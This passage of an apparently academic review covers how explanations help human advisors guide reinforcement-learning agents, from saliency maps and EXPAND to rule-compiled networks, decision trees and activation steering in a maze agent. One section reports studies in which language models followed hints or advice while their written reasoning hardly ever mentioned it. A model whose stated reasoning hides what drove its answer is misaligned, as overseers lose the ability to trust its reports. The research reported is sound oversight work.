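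Some of the agents Blüml and colleagues tested choose actions using decision trees over objects such as the ball and the paddles. These agents lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games, which was better than the ordinary PPO agent, but they still failed after many changes to the gameplay. Even a policy that people can read can depend on the wrong clue, although a reader has a chance of noticing it.

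### Impossible, unreliable or too expensive

The claim that limited explainability hinders guidance could mean that nobody can explain a network, that the available explanations are unreliable, or that explanations require too much work from an advisor. The evidence does not show that networks are impossible to explain. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) come close to that claim in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, where they write that tracing and explaining every parameter of a network is intractable, and that the lack of explainability makes it difficult to insert human guidance into training. But an advisor doesn't need an account of every parameter. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and opened the wall, and so established that their agent goes right, which is what an advisor most needs to know. FAX also obtained true answers to narrow questions by editing the state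 and running the policy.

The evidence supports the claim that present explanations are unreliable. Saliency maps did not show how agents used the tunnel, the score or the opponent's paddle, and four out of five predictions based on the raw output of explanation tools were wrong. Most of this evidence comes from video games, and none of these experiments involved an agent that had learned from human advice. Qing and colleagues add that the field has no agreed definition of explainability or standard way to evaluate it, so scores for different methods are difficult to compare.

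An advisor can test an explanation by changing the situation and running the policy again. This requires a simulator, or at least editable inputs. It also requires an idea of what to change, since an advisor who never thinks of moving the coin will not discover that the agent ignores it.

There is less evidence about how much computation explanations require. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* describes saliency maps and similar methods as computationally demanding and hard for non-experts to use. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, FAX used about 38,700 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) to answer each question, compared with 14,900 for the same system without the reliability checks. Using about 2.6 times as many tokens may be acceptable for a few important decisions, but not for every step of training.

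The advisor's time may be the tighter limit. If the Deep TAMER trainers had spent ten seconds reading an explanation before each of their 1,000 or so signals, this would have added almost three hours to a 15-minute session. Retzlaff and colleagues propose measuring how many milliseconds a system takes to produce an explanation during training, but a faster system would not shorten the reading. An advisor would have to choose which decisions to ask about, and may not know in advance which ones contain a hidden mistake.

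## Using explanations while giving advice

An advisor can give explanations as well as read them. "Don't go right, because of the hole" gives the agent more information than "don't go right", and the advisor can say it without knowing anything about the network's weights.

### Marking what matters in an image

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) presents EXPAND, a system in which a trainer labels actions "good" or "bad" and marks the parts of the image that matter for the decision. The agent is a deep Q-network that also learns from the game's rewards. Every few episodes, the system shows the trainer a recording of the agent's play.

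A label changes the network only if the two disagree. If the trainer calls an action good but another action has a higher estimate, the training error is the gap between them. If the trainer calls the agent's favourite action bad, the error is

Q(s,a) − [max Q(s,a′) − m],

where the maximum runs over the other actions and m is a fixed margin. Suppose the car's network gives "right" a value of 0.6 and "down" 0.5, with a margin of 0.05. The label "bad" for "right" then produces an error of 0.15, which training reduces by lowering the first value or raising the second.

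The marks add a reason to the label in four steps:

1. The trainer draws boxes around the relevant objects, such as the car and the hole.
2. A program makes several copies of the image and blurs everything outside the boxes, by a different amount in each copy.
3. The system applies the trainer's label to the copies as well as to the original.
4. It adds a penalty if the network's values for a copy differ from its values for the original.

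(One of the published formulas has the boxes the wrong way round and would blur the relevant objects, but the text makes the intention clear.)

If the network relies on a shadow beside the hole, blurring the shadow changes the network's values, and the penalty trains it to stop relying on the shadow. This works even if nobody has noticed that the network was using it.

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a simple taxi game and four Atari games, mostly with simulated trainers. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND learned a nearly optimal policy with 35% fewer labels. In the racing game Enduro, it reached a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, while a version of TAMER that also learns from rewards took 120,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the boxes made no difference. Blurring or cropping images without regard to the boxes did not help in any of the games, so the benefit came from what the trainer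 had marked.

Human trainers took part only in Enduro. An object detector highlighted the cars and lanes, and the trainers marked the relevant ones by removing the other highlights. In 30 minutes they gave an average of 2,026 labels with marks, or 2,405 labels without. The agent learned better from the labels with marks, even though there were fewer of them, but each method had only three runs.

Guan and colleagues also tried correcting the network's own explanation by penalising the network during training when its saliency map did not match the trainer's boxes. The agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games, and they suggest that matching the map to the boxes conflicted with earning rewards. EXPAND does not need a saliency map because it trains the network's outputs directly.

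However, EXPAND teaches a network what to ignore and cannot make it use what the trainer marked. If a trainer put a box around the coin in every CoinRun level, a policy that always goes right would pass the test. Blurring the rest of the picture would not change its choice, so the designer would still have to move the coin.

### Preferences with reasons

A person who compares two clips of an agent's behaviour can also say why one is better. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes DROPJ, which uses such reasons to teach a simulated racing car to stay off the grass. Because a real car could do damage while it learns, the person gives all the advice inside a *world model*, a neural-network simulator trained on recordings of earlier drives.

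The person first drives in the world model for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The system cuts these drives into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe, and picks the better one only if both are. The answers become a label that a reward model learns to predict.

| Answers | Probability that the first clip is better |
|---|---|
| **Only the first clip is safe** | 1 |
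| **Both are safe, and the first is better** | 0.75 |
| **Both are unsafe, or equally good** | 0.5 |
| **Both are safe, and the second is better** | 0.25 |
| **Only the second clip is safe** | 0 |

If people gave no reasons for their preferences, every clear preference would have a label of 1 or 0. The Bradley-Terry model can fit a label of 0.75 exactly, with a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the clips' total rewards. It can never fit a label of 1 exactly, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart. DROPJ therefore prioritizes safety by limiting how much the car can gain from driving faster. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this priority as a theorem, but they prove only that comparisons about safety influence training more strongly. This does not guarantee that the car will drive safely.

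To drive, the car simulates many sequences of actions in the world model and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. After 500 comparisons, it spent significantly less time on the grass than a car trained on the same kind of preferences without reasons (p = 0.02). It also earned significantly less reward, because it slowed down for bends. Giving reasons increased the time per comparison from 7.4 to 7.9 seconds.

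DROPJ is more sensitive to wrong answers about unsafe clips than to wrong answers about safe ones. It did only slightly worse when Kazantzidis and colleagues falsified 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but it broke down when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. A second person who labelled the same clips disagreed with the first on only 2% of the pairs involving an unsafe clip, excluding pairs that either of them skipped. Errors may be more common in tasks where danger is harder to recognise.

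The reward model receives only a number, without the person's reason for it. The person may be thinking of the grass, but the model has to infer what was unsafe. The car's driving was largely unaffected when either the grass or the road changed colour, but it was much worse when both changed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to associate grey with the road and green with the grass, and they suggest varying the colours in the training recordings. Putting a box around the grass, as in EXPAND, would not have corrected this association, because the grass inside the box would still be green.

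### Do advisors teach better when they see an explanation?

Retzlaff and colleagues recommend that explanations during training be understandable to experts in the task and not interrupt the exchange with the agent. Two controlled experiments tested whether explanations help the person teach the agent. In both, the explanations were examples of the agent's behaviour, much like a policy summary.

In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024), 26 university staff and students taught a simulated robot to reach one of two goals on a grid. They gave demonstrations in rounds of five. After each round, one group watched five examples of the robot's current behavior, with successes and failures in their true proportions. The other group saw no examples until the end. Both groups could see the percentage of starting positions from which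 the robot reached a goal.

Everyone who saw the examples brought this figure to 100%. In the other group, four people had not reached 100% after ten rounds. The group with examples needed fewer demonstrations and was better at predicting the robot's next move at the end, averaging 4.0 out of 5 correct compared with 3.3 for the other group. The examples apparently showed participants which parts of the grid still needed teaching. One participant without examples gave up because the percentage had stopped changing.

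The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the robot, how well they thought they understood it or how demanding they found the task. Their opinions alone would not have revealed the benefit. However, the experiment used demonstrations, and the robot learned a separate reward for each cell, so the results provide little evidence about interpreting a neural network.

The choice of examples also matters. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sena and Howard in which examples improved teaching when they showed how far the robot's skill extended. Examples from positions the person had already taught, or had chosen to look at, made no significant difference.

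In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell if their advice has worked. They analysed results from 280 participants, who corrected an agent's moves in a grid world with coloured balls and lava. After each of five rounds, the system proposed a new policy. Three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and could then accept or reject the new one. The first group saw the policies on the grid where they had just given advice, the second on a random grid, and the third on the grid where the policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically.

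In the control group, only 65% of the updates improved the agent's average score across all the grids. When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the most revealing grid judged the update correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the grid they had just worked on. The final agents scored 9.77 on average with the most revealing grid, 9.02 with a random grid and 8.11 in the control group. The comparison with the control group exaggerates the value of the demonstration, because that group could not reject bad updates.

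The familiar grid was the less useful display, but participants who saw it gave higher ratings for how clearly it showed the effect of their feedback, probably because they could recognise their own corrections. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly.

The system had to score both policies with the correct reward to find the most revealing grid. If advice is needed because nobody can write down that reward, a designer could look for grids where the policies behave most differently, but would not know which differences matter. The system also chose each new policy from a set it had trained in advance, so the experiment did not test what a network learns from corrections.

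More information does not always lead to better teaching. In an experiment with 51 people who trained a TAMER agent, information about the agent's uncertainty or performance could lead them to train longer and give more feedback, but only the information about performance improved the agent. Gu and colleagues also cite research on human-robot teams in which explanations increased people's mental load and either did not improve their performance or reduced it.

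Advisors in these experiments did not receive a saliency map or any other account of a network's internal workings. The results support showing advisors what an agent does, especially where it fails, but the experiments did not test whether explaining why the agent behaves that way would improve the advice further.

### Advice in words

People usually give reasons in words, which an agent can use only if something connects the words to its situation and actions. Krening and Feigh's experiment needed only four direction words, and a fixed rule translated each one into a move, but translating sentences requires a more flexible method.

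An early system for deep reinforcement learning, A3PS, turns advice in ordinary English into a second policy. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, trained it on 1,935 examples of people explaining moves in the game Frogger. One network learned to write advice for a new screen image, in the way that other networks write captions. A second network read this advice together with the image and gave each action a score. The system combined these scores, A_adv, with those of an ordinary PPO agent, A_exp:

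π = softmax(αA_adv + (1 − α)A_exp)

If both sets of scores are log probabilities, this raises each policy to the power of its weight and multiplies the two, which is close to the product that Advise uses. The weight α fell in steps to 0 over about 6,000 episodes, after which the agent relied on its own experience.

With frequent rewards, the advised agent quickly learned a good policy, while the unadvised one struggled for about 3,000 episodes but eventually caught up. When the agent only gained 400 points for reaching the goal and lost 20 for dying, the unadvised agent learned to stay where it was. Tasrin and colleagues report that advice helped here too. But part of the gain may come from copying people's actions, because the examples recorded those as well as their words, and the unadvised agent had access to neither.

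Large language models have made translating advice much easier because they have learned from enormous amounts of text. In Hi Robot, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, one model turns a person's request or correction into short commands, and a second turns the commands into movements. A person can read the commands to see how the system interpreted the advice, but can't see how the second model carries out the commands.

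A language model can also be the policy that receives the advice. Its state is the text so far, and its actions are the next pieces of text. An instruction becomes part of the input, so the policy is π(a|s,c), where c is the advice. Training on many instructions paired with suitable responses adjusts the model's weights until its output depends on the instruction in the right way. The model can then follow a new instruction by generalising from these examples, as an image classifier does with a new photograph, without anyone needing to understand the weights.

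Putting advice in the input also avoids several problems of training it into a network. The weights stay unchanged, so the advice cannot interfere with the model's behaviour in other conversations, and the advisor can remove it by deleting the text. The advisor can also measure its effect by running the model with and without it. If the probability of "right" falls from 0.30 to 0.04 when the input includes "avoid the hole", the advice caused the difference. However, the advice lasts only while it is in the input, nobody explicitly sets how strongly it influences the model, and the words may affect the model differently from how the advisor intended.

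Comparing a model's answers before and after advice can also be misleading, because the model may improve just by trying again. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) measures this effect on difficult mathematics problems, with other language models giving the advice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the tenth attempt. The first-attempt figures are approximate.

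| Model | First attempt | Retrying without feedback | Its own feedback | Best advisor's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-8B** | 10 | 24.6 | 20.7 | 51.8 |
| **Gemma4-E4B** | 45 | 56.6 | 52.9 | 66.4 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 10 | 34.4 | 62.9 | 68.0 |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 13 | 61.7 | 72.5 | 72.5 |

Llama-8B benefited greatly from a better advisor. Qwen3.5-27B made most of its improvement by retrying, and none of the other models gave it better feedback than it gave itself. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of an advisor, because it shows whichever one turned out best for each model. A human advisor who saw only the final answers could easily take credit for improvements that would have happened anyway.

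### Stated reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An advisor can read this reasoning in ordinary language, and it may even mention the advice. But, as with robot policies that write out their reasoning, the text may not determine the action. The same doubt applies to A3PS, where the network that scored the actions received the image as well as the written advice, so its scores may not have depended on the advice.

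A language model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in about 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. One of the hints was a kind of advice, a remark that a professor thought a certain answer was correct. A model can therefore follow advice that doesn't appear in its reasoning, and an advisor who searches the reasoning for the advice will underestimate its influence.

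These models are old, and the percentages may differ for newer ones. But if a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, seeing no sign of a misunderstanding there is only weak evidence that the model has understood the advice.

Stated reasoning can still help an advisor find mistakes. If the car's model outputs an explanation that "the hole" means the dark patch on the left, the advisor can correct it with little effort, even if the explanation played no part in the decision. Confirming that the model has understood the advice takes more work. The advisor can move the hole, or remove the advice from the input, and see whether the model's choice changes as it should.

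## Policies structured so that advice can be written in

A designer can build a policy in which a single part represents a piece of advice, unlike in an ordinary network. The advisor's rule becomes a unit, a branch or a named condition, and the agent keeps learning from there.

### Compiling a rule into a network

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) wrote advice into RATLE, their Q-learning network. An observer watched the agent and could write suggestions in a simple programming language at any point in training. The system turned each suggestion into new units in the network, and Q-learning adjusted the weights of these units along with all the others.

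Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik (2002), in *A System for Building Intelligent Agents that Learn to Retrieve and Extract Information*, describe the conversion for a later system from the same research group, an assistant that searches the web. Each simple rule becomes one hidden unit. Each condition in the rule is an input to the unit with a weight of 5, and the unit's threshold is 5(n − 0.5) for a rule with n conditions. The unit subtracts the threshold from the sum of its weighted inputs and applies the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

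The rule "if an enemy is near and east is clear, go east" has two conditions, so its unit has a threshold of 7.5. That unit feeds into the "go east" output with a weight that depends on how strongly the advisor worded the advice. The last column assumes a weight of 2.5.

| Conditions that hold | Sum minus threshold | Unit's output | Added to Q(s, east) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.31 |
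| **Only one** | −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| **Neither** | −7.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A negative condition such as "no obstacle to the east" can also be encoded. The obstacle gets a weight of −5 and doesn't count towards n, which lowers the threshold to 2.5 and gives the same results.

When the advice is inserted, its side effects are small and known in advance. The estimate for going east rises by 2.31 where the rule applies and by at most 0.19 elsewhere, and the estimates for other actions don't change. If the advice is bad, Q-learning can cancel most of it by reducing the single weight between the unit and the output. This may be why, as Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik report, the 1996 agent quickly learned to ignore bad advice.

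An earlier conference paper, Maclin and Shavlik's *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, tested the method in a video game. The agent could move or push in four directions, or do nothing, and its sensors measured how much of each surrounding sector each type of object filled. Nandivada's lecture slides, *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (2000), give the results for four sets of advice. The advised agents trained for 1,000 episodes before receiving advice and 2,000 after, while the unadvised agent trained for 3,000.

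| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Reward objects collected | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| **Simple moves** | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| **Non-local moves** | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| **Eliminating enemies** | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| **What to do when surrounded** | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four sets of advice raised the reward significantly, and two of them had their largest effect on the behavior they addressed. Advice about eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number captured, and advice about being surrounded kept the agent alive longest. The agent reached about the same level whether it received the advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000.

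A rule written into a known place in the network may no longer be recognizable there after training. The compiler also links the new unit to other inputs, with weights at or near zero, so that training can refine the rule. Suppose "wall to the north" gains a weight of 3. When an enemy is near, there is a wall to the north and east is blocked, the unit now receives 5 + 3 − 7.5 = 0.5 and outputs 0.62. This output favors going east even though east isn't clear, so a designer who still reads the unit as the original rule will be wrong about the agent.

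Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik admit that it is difficult to understand what their networks have learned, and they built a program that draws the units and links for inspection. Users can also retract a rule, which deletes its units and links. But the rest of the network has by then trained alongside the rule, so deleting it may not restore the behaviour from before the advice.

The same research group later tried leaving the network's structure unchanged. In *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues treat advice as a soft constraint. The agent incurs a penalty for departing from the advice, and the penalty carries less weight as the agent gains experience. The advice stays readable because it never changes, but it describes what the advisor asked for, not necessarily what the agent learned.

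### Decision trees that keep learning

An ordinary decision tree is readable but can't learn by gradient descent, because its tests have only two outcomes. A *differentiable decision tree* replaces each test with a gradual one. Andrew Silva and Matthew Gombolay used such trees to give an agent human rules to start from, in *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Each node computes

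D = σ(α(w·x − c)),

where x is the list of input features, w gives each feature a weight, c is a threshold and α controls how sharp the test is. The node sends a share D of the decision down one branch and 1 − D down the other. At the end of each path is a leaf with a weight for every action. The tree multiplies the shares along each path, uses the results to weight the leaves, and adds them up.

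In Cart-Pole, an advisor might suggest "if the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right". The cart's position is the first of four features, so the node starts with w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and c = 0. One leaf puts all its weight on "left" and the other on "right". With α = 1 and the cart at position 2, D is σ(2) = 0.88, so "left" gets a weight of 0.88 and "right" 0.12. Policy-gradient training then adjusts the feature weights, the thresholds and the leaves.

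The tree can also grow if the advisor's rules are too simple. The program trains a deeper copy alongside the tree, and adds a branch from the copy once that branch's leaves are more decisive than the leaf they would replace.

Silva and Gombolay tested the method on two standard control tasks and two tasks based on the strategy game StarCraft II, and report that it outperformed ordinary and recurrent networks. Rules from people who hadn't been taught the method raised the expected reward by more than 80% over the baselines before the agent was trained, and by more than 60% afterward. The ordinary networks started without this knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tree structure.

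### Whether the rule is still readable

Training can improve a rule and still leave it readable. Suppose the Cart-Pole node ends up with a weight of 1 for position and 0.8 for velocity. The node now tests whether position + 0.8 × velocity is above 0, which roughly means "if the cart is about to be right of centre". An advisor can understand this rule and may even agree that it is better than the original.

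But training does not reward the tree for staying readable. Each of the 15 nodes has a threshold and a weight for each of the four features, so the advisor has 60 weights and 15 thresholds to interpret. Because the tests are gradual, all 16 leaves contribute something to every decision, so no single path explains the choice. A weight near the root also affects nearly every state, so interference can occur in a tree as it does in a network.

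One remedy is to convert the trained tree into an ordinary one by keeping only the most important feature in each node and making the test sharp. In the example, the node would again test position alone. At position 0.5 and velocity −1, the trained node favours "right", since 0.5 − 0.8 is below 0, but the simplified node chooses "left". The advisor would therefore be reading a different policy from the one training produced. Relying on the simplified tree is safe only if it is also the one that selects actions and someone has tested it.

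Sascha Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2025). Their system trains a tree with sharp, single-feature tests from the start, so people read the same tree that was trained. It therefore needs no fidelity score, unlike a surrogate tree fitted to a network afterwards.

### Policies built on named concepts

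A tree over four physical measurements is readable because each measurement has a name, whereas a tree over the pixels of a screen would not be. For images, designers can add a stage that turns the picture into named *concepts*, such as the positions of objects and the distances between them, and use only those as the policy's input.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Quentin Delfosse and colleagues describe agents that choose actions from the properties of objects and the relations between them. The researchers inspected the concepts behind an agent's moves in Pong and found that it had learned a shortcut, relying on the opponent's paddle. They then removed the concepts that involved the opponent, and the agent learned to play without them.

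Removing a concept is a firmer correction than blurring part of an image during training, as EXPAND does, because the policy can't use information that it never receives. It is also cruder, because a good Pong player may want to know where the opponent is in order to aim away from it, and an agent without that concept can't learn to do so. The agent can also relearn the shortcut if one of the remaining concepts carries the same information.

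### Naming the reasons for an action

Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, let the advisor state which concepts justify an action. Their system, RAEL, describes each screen of an Atari game with logical statements about the objects in it. It estimates Q-values with a set of regression trees that test these statements, so the policy is not a neural network. After each round of training, RAEL finds the state in which the action probabilities are most even and asks the expert about it. (As on the Frozen Lake, even probabilities don't always mean that the agent needs help.)

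In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. In one of Golivand and colleagues' examples, eight statements describe the state. Two divers are visible, the submarine is below and to the right of both, it faces left, and its oxygen is low. The expert advises moving up. If the expert gives no reason, RAEL applies the advice only where all eight statements hold. If the expert adds "because the oxygen is low", RAEL applies it whenever the oxygen is low.

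The expert answered at most three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest. The table shows the average return after 300,000 training steps and the percentage of reference rules that the learned policy satisfied.

| | Kangaroo: return | Kangaroo: rules satisfied | Seaquest: return | Seaquest: rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | not given | 25% | not given | 21% |
| **Action only** | 51 | 75% | 40 | 44% |
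| **Action and conditions** | 55 | 100% | 110 | 75% |

Stating the conditions made little difference to the return in Kangaroo but nearly tripled it in Seaquest, probably because Seaquest has more objects, so advice without conditions rarely fits a second state. The returns are hard to judge, however, because Golivand and colleagues do not report how much RAEL's results varied between runs. They also removed the coconuts from Kangaroo and the missiles from Seaquest.

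GPT-5, a language model, generated the reference rules as predictions of what good play would involve. A high percentage therefore shows that the agent's policy resembles the play GPT-5 predicted. Kangaroo had only four reference rules, so scores of 75% and 100% differ by one rule.

A readable rule can still have consequences its author did not foresee. Before training an agent on a version of Kangaroo without threats, Golivand and colleagues gave it the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". The agent began to climb down the ladder so that it could climb up again, because the advice had inflated the value of going up. This is the same kind of loop as in the bicycle experiment, even though anyone can read this advice and would probably approve of it.

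The result is not entirely clear. With this type of advice alone, the agent still satisfied all three reference rules for the simplified game, and the number fell to two only when the researchers added reward shaping. Either the loop was worse with shaping, or the reference rules did not capture it.

RAEL's update rule may contribute to such problems even when the expert gives advice during training. Golivand and colleagues call the advice a soft constraint because the agent follows it only some of the time. But when the agent takes the advised action in a matching state, RAEL sets that action's value at least a small margin above every other action's. If going up has an estimated value of 2, the best alternative has 3 and the margin is 0.1, RAEL records 3.1 for going up. As long as RAEL keeps applying this correction, poor rewards can't lower the advised action's value below the others.

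### Rules for part of a task

Writing rules for an entire task is hard, and an advisor may know what to do only in certain situations, such as next to lava. *HLG* (Chen and Cao, 2024) therefore uses human rules as a *local guide*, encoded in a differentiable decision tree. A switching function determines whether the guide covers the current state. If it does, the guide selects the action; otherwise, an ordinary network does.

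A fixed guide gives the agent a good start, but Chen and Cao point out that the agent can't correct any flaws in the guide. Their second version lets a trained model adjust the guide's action by up to a limit Φ. The influence of these adjustments grows from near 0 towards 1 during training. A person sets Φ, choosing a small value where mistakes are dangerous. The limit is easy to interpret for a steering angle. If the guide steers 20° left and Φ is 5°, the car will steer between 15° and 25° left whatever the model has learned. Chen and Cao tested the method in a grid world with discrete moves, but they don't explain what adding a number to an action means there.

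In that test, the agent had to cross a grid with lava while seeing only part of it. Chen and Cao report an improvement of at least 25% in training efficiency and exploration over PPO and over Silva and Gombolay's method with the same human rules. Their paper is a three-page abstract about one task, so the result is preliminary. It suggests that combining rules for part of a task with an unconstrained network for the rest can work better than using a tree for the whole task.

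### Structures written by language models

All these methods need someone to translate advice into nodes, weights or logical statements. Language models can now do some of this translation. Zhu (2026), in *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, describes two systems in which a language model writes the structure of a policy from instructions in ordinary English. The policy then learns its numerical parameters from demonstrations. This is imitation learning, because the policy learns to copy a person's actions and receives no reward.

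In *InterPReT* (2026), a person might tell a simulated racing car to "try to stay in the middle of the road". A language model extracts the features that the instruction refers to and fills in what the person left out, including how the car's position on the road should affect the steering. In this case it wrote a weighted sum of summaries of the road and the car's current heading, and the demonstrations determine the weights. The person can watch the result, add instructions or demonstrations, and have the system revise the policy. Zhu reports a user study in which people without technical training obtained dependable policies this way.

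The policy is readable in that its structure is a short program with meaningful names. But the language model made some of the design choices, and someone who can't read code is unlikely to notice a bad one. Reinforcement learning could also adjust the weights, much as it does in Silva and Gombolay's trees, but Zhu's two systems learn only from demonstrations.

### What the structure costs

The first drawback is the work of supplying rules and concepts. To make their web assistant find people's home pages, Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik wrote 76 general rules in a day, then spent parts of another two or three days improving them on 100 examples. That is a modest effort, but they understood the task well, and it is harder to know in advance which distinctions a policy will need. Golivand and colleagues note that in the simplified Kangaroo, the single statement "left of the ladder" covers at least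 6ⁿ different images if the player is n steps away. An agent that receives only this statement can't learn the right move if that move depends on the distance to the ladder.

Perception may also remain opaque. Suppose the hole detector on the camera-equipped car is a network that misses each hole independently with a 2% probability. On a route with five holes, the car will miss at least one on about 10% of trips. The rule "if there is a hole to the right, do not move right" would still be readable and correct, so reading it would not reveal the problem. The advisor can at least test the detector separately by comparing its output with the camera image, which is much easier than testing how an undivided network represents "right".

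A readable policy can perform as well as a neural network. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees Applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Silva, Gombolay and colleagues report that gradual trees equalled or outperformed a neural network in every task they tried. Delfosse and colleagues' concept-based agents were competitive with ordinary deep agents on Atari games. In imitation learning, the first of the two systems in Zhu's thesis, described in *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (2025), learned Lunar Lander and Car Racing from fewer demonstrations than an unstructured model and was less affected by noise after training. However, these tasks have features or objects that people can easily name, which favours structured policies.

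RAEL's lead over neural networks is weaker evidence. After 300,000 steps, RAEL had an average return of 55 in Kangaroo and 110 in Seaquest, while a PPO agent had 0 in both. But the PPO agent received no advice, and Golivand and colleagues acknowledge that networks typically need millions of steps. BlendRL, which combines logical rules with a network, also scored 0 in both games, although they describe it as the state of the art among relational methods for these games. The comparison shows which method learns fastest at first, but gives little evidence of how well each would eventually play.

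Speed during play can be another reason to keep a network. Golivand and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that logical reasoning is too slow for dangerous moments that need a quick reaction, and that a policy could use a network in those moments and rules in calmer ones. An advisor could then read the agent's rules for reaching the ladder, but not what it does when a monkey attacks.

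## Steering a network through its internal activations

Designers who build a policy on named concepts decide in advance what each part represents. Researchers can also look for such parts in an ordinary network after it has been trained. If they find the activations that track the hole in the car's camera image, a designer could warn the network about the hole by changing those activations. Unlike most ways of guiding a network, this requires some understanding of how the network works.

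### Reading a concept and changing it

A network's *activations* are the numbers it passes from one layer to the next. They depend on the camera image, while the network's weights stay the same from image to image. In many image networks, the activations form a stack of grids called *channels*, and each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a position in the image.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations. To train one, researchers run the network on many images, record the activations h, and label each image "hole on the right" or "no hole". They then fit a vector w so that the score w·h is high when there is a hole on the right.

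Even a very accurate probe doesn't prove that the policy uses the concept. Suppose one activation responds to holes and another to the shadows beside them, and the policy steers the car using only the first. If every hole in the images has a shadow, a probe that reads only the second activation will detect holes perfectly. But if a researcher raises that activation, the probe will detect a hole that isn't there and the car will drive as before.

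Raising an activation to see whether behaviour follows is a *causal intervention*. Researchers often add the probe's own vector,

h′ = h + αw,

where α sets the strength of the change. Testing a saliency map means editing the picture, whereas this edits what the network has computed from it.

### The cheese in the maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to study goal misgeneralisation. The agent's task is to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, so the agent sometimes heads for that corner when the cheese is elsewhere. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

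A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. The researchers looked at how these changed when the cheese moved and found 11 channels that tracked its position. To check, they replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese, but also some other information.

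The researchers then set a single activation to 5.5, as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot in the maze, and the agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. They also removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes, this mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

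These figures are probabilities per move, not success rates. At 0.647 per move, an agent would follow a ten-move route exactly only 1.3% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the path to the top right corner were the hardest to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so the researchers had not found everything the network uses to locate cheese.

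Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations with the cheese in the maze and subtracting its activations without it. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the point of choice. Adding it had no effect. They suggest that subtraction mostly hides the cheese from the network, since the agent then usually behaves as it does in a maze without cheese.

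If someone subtracted a "hole vector" from the car's activations as advice, it might keep the car from detecting the hole instead of making it more careful. A warning would have to add the representation of a hole that isn't there, and would work only if the car already avoids holes. The cheese vector also depends on position, because a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original spot.

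### Planned moves in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to plan. Several researchers have studied a type of network called DRC, which learns the game by reinforcement learning. It runs three layers three times before each move, and each of its channels has one position for every square of the board.

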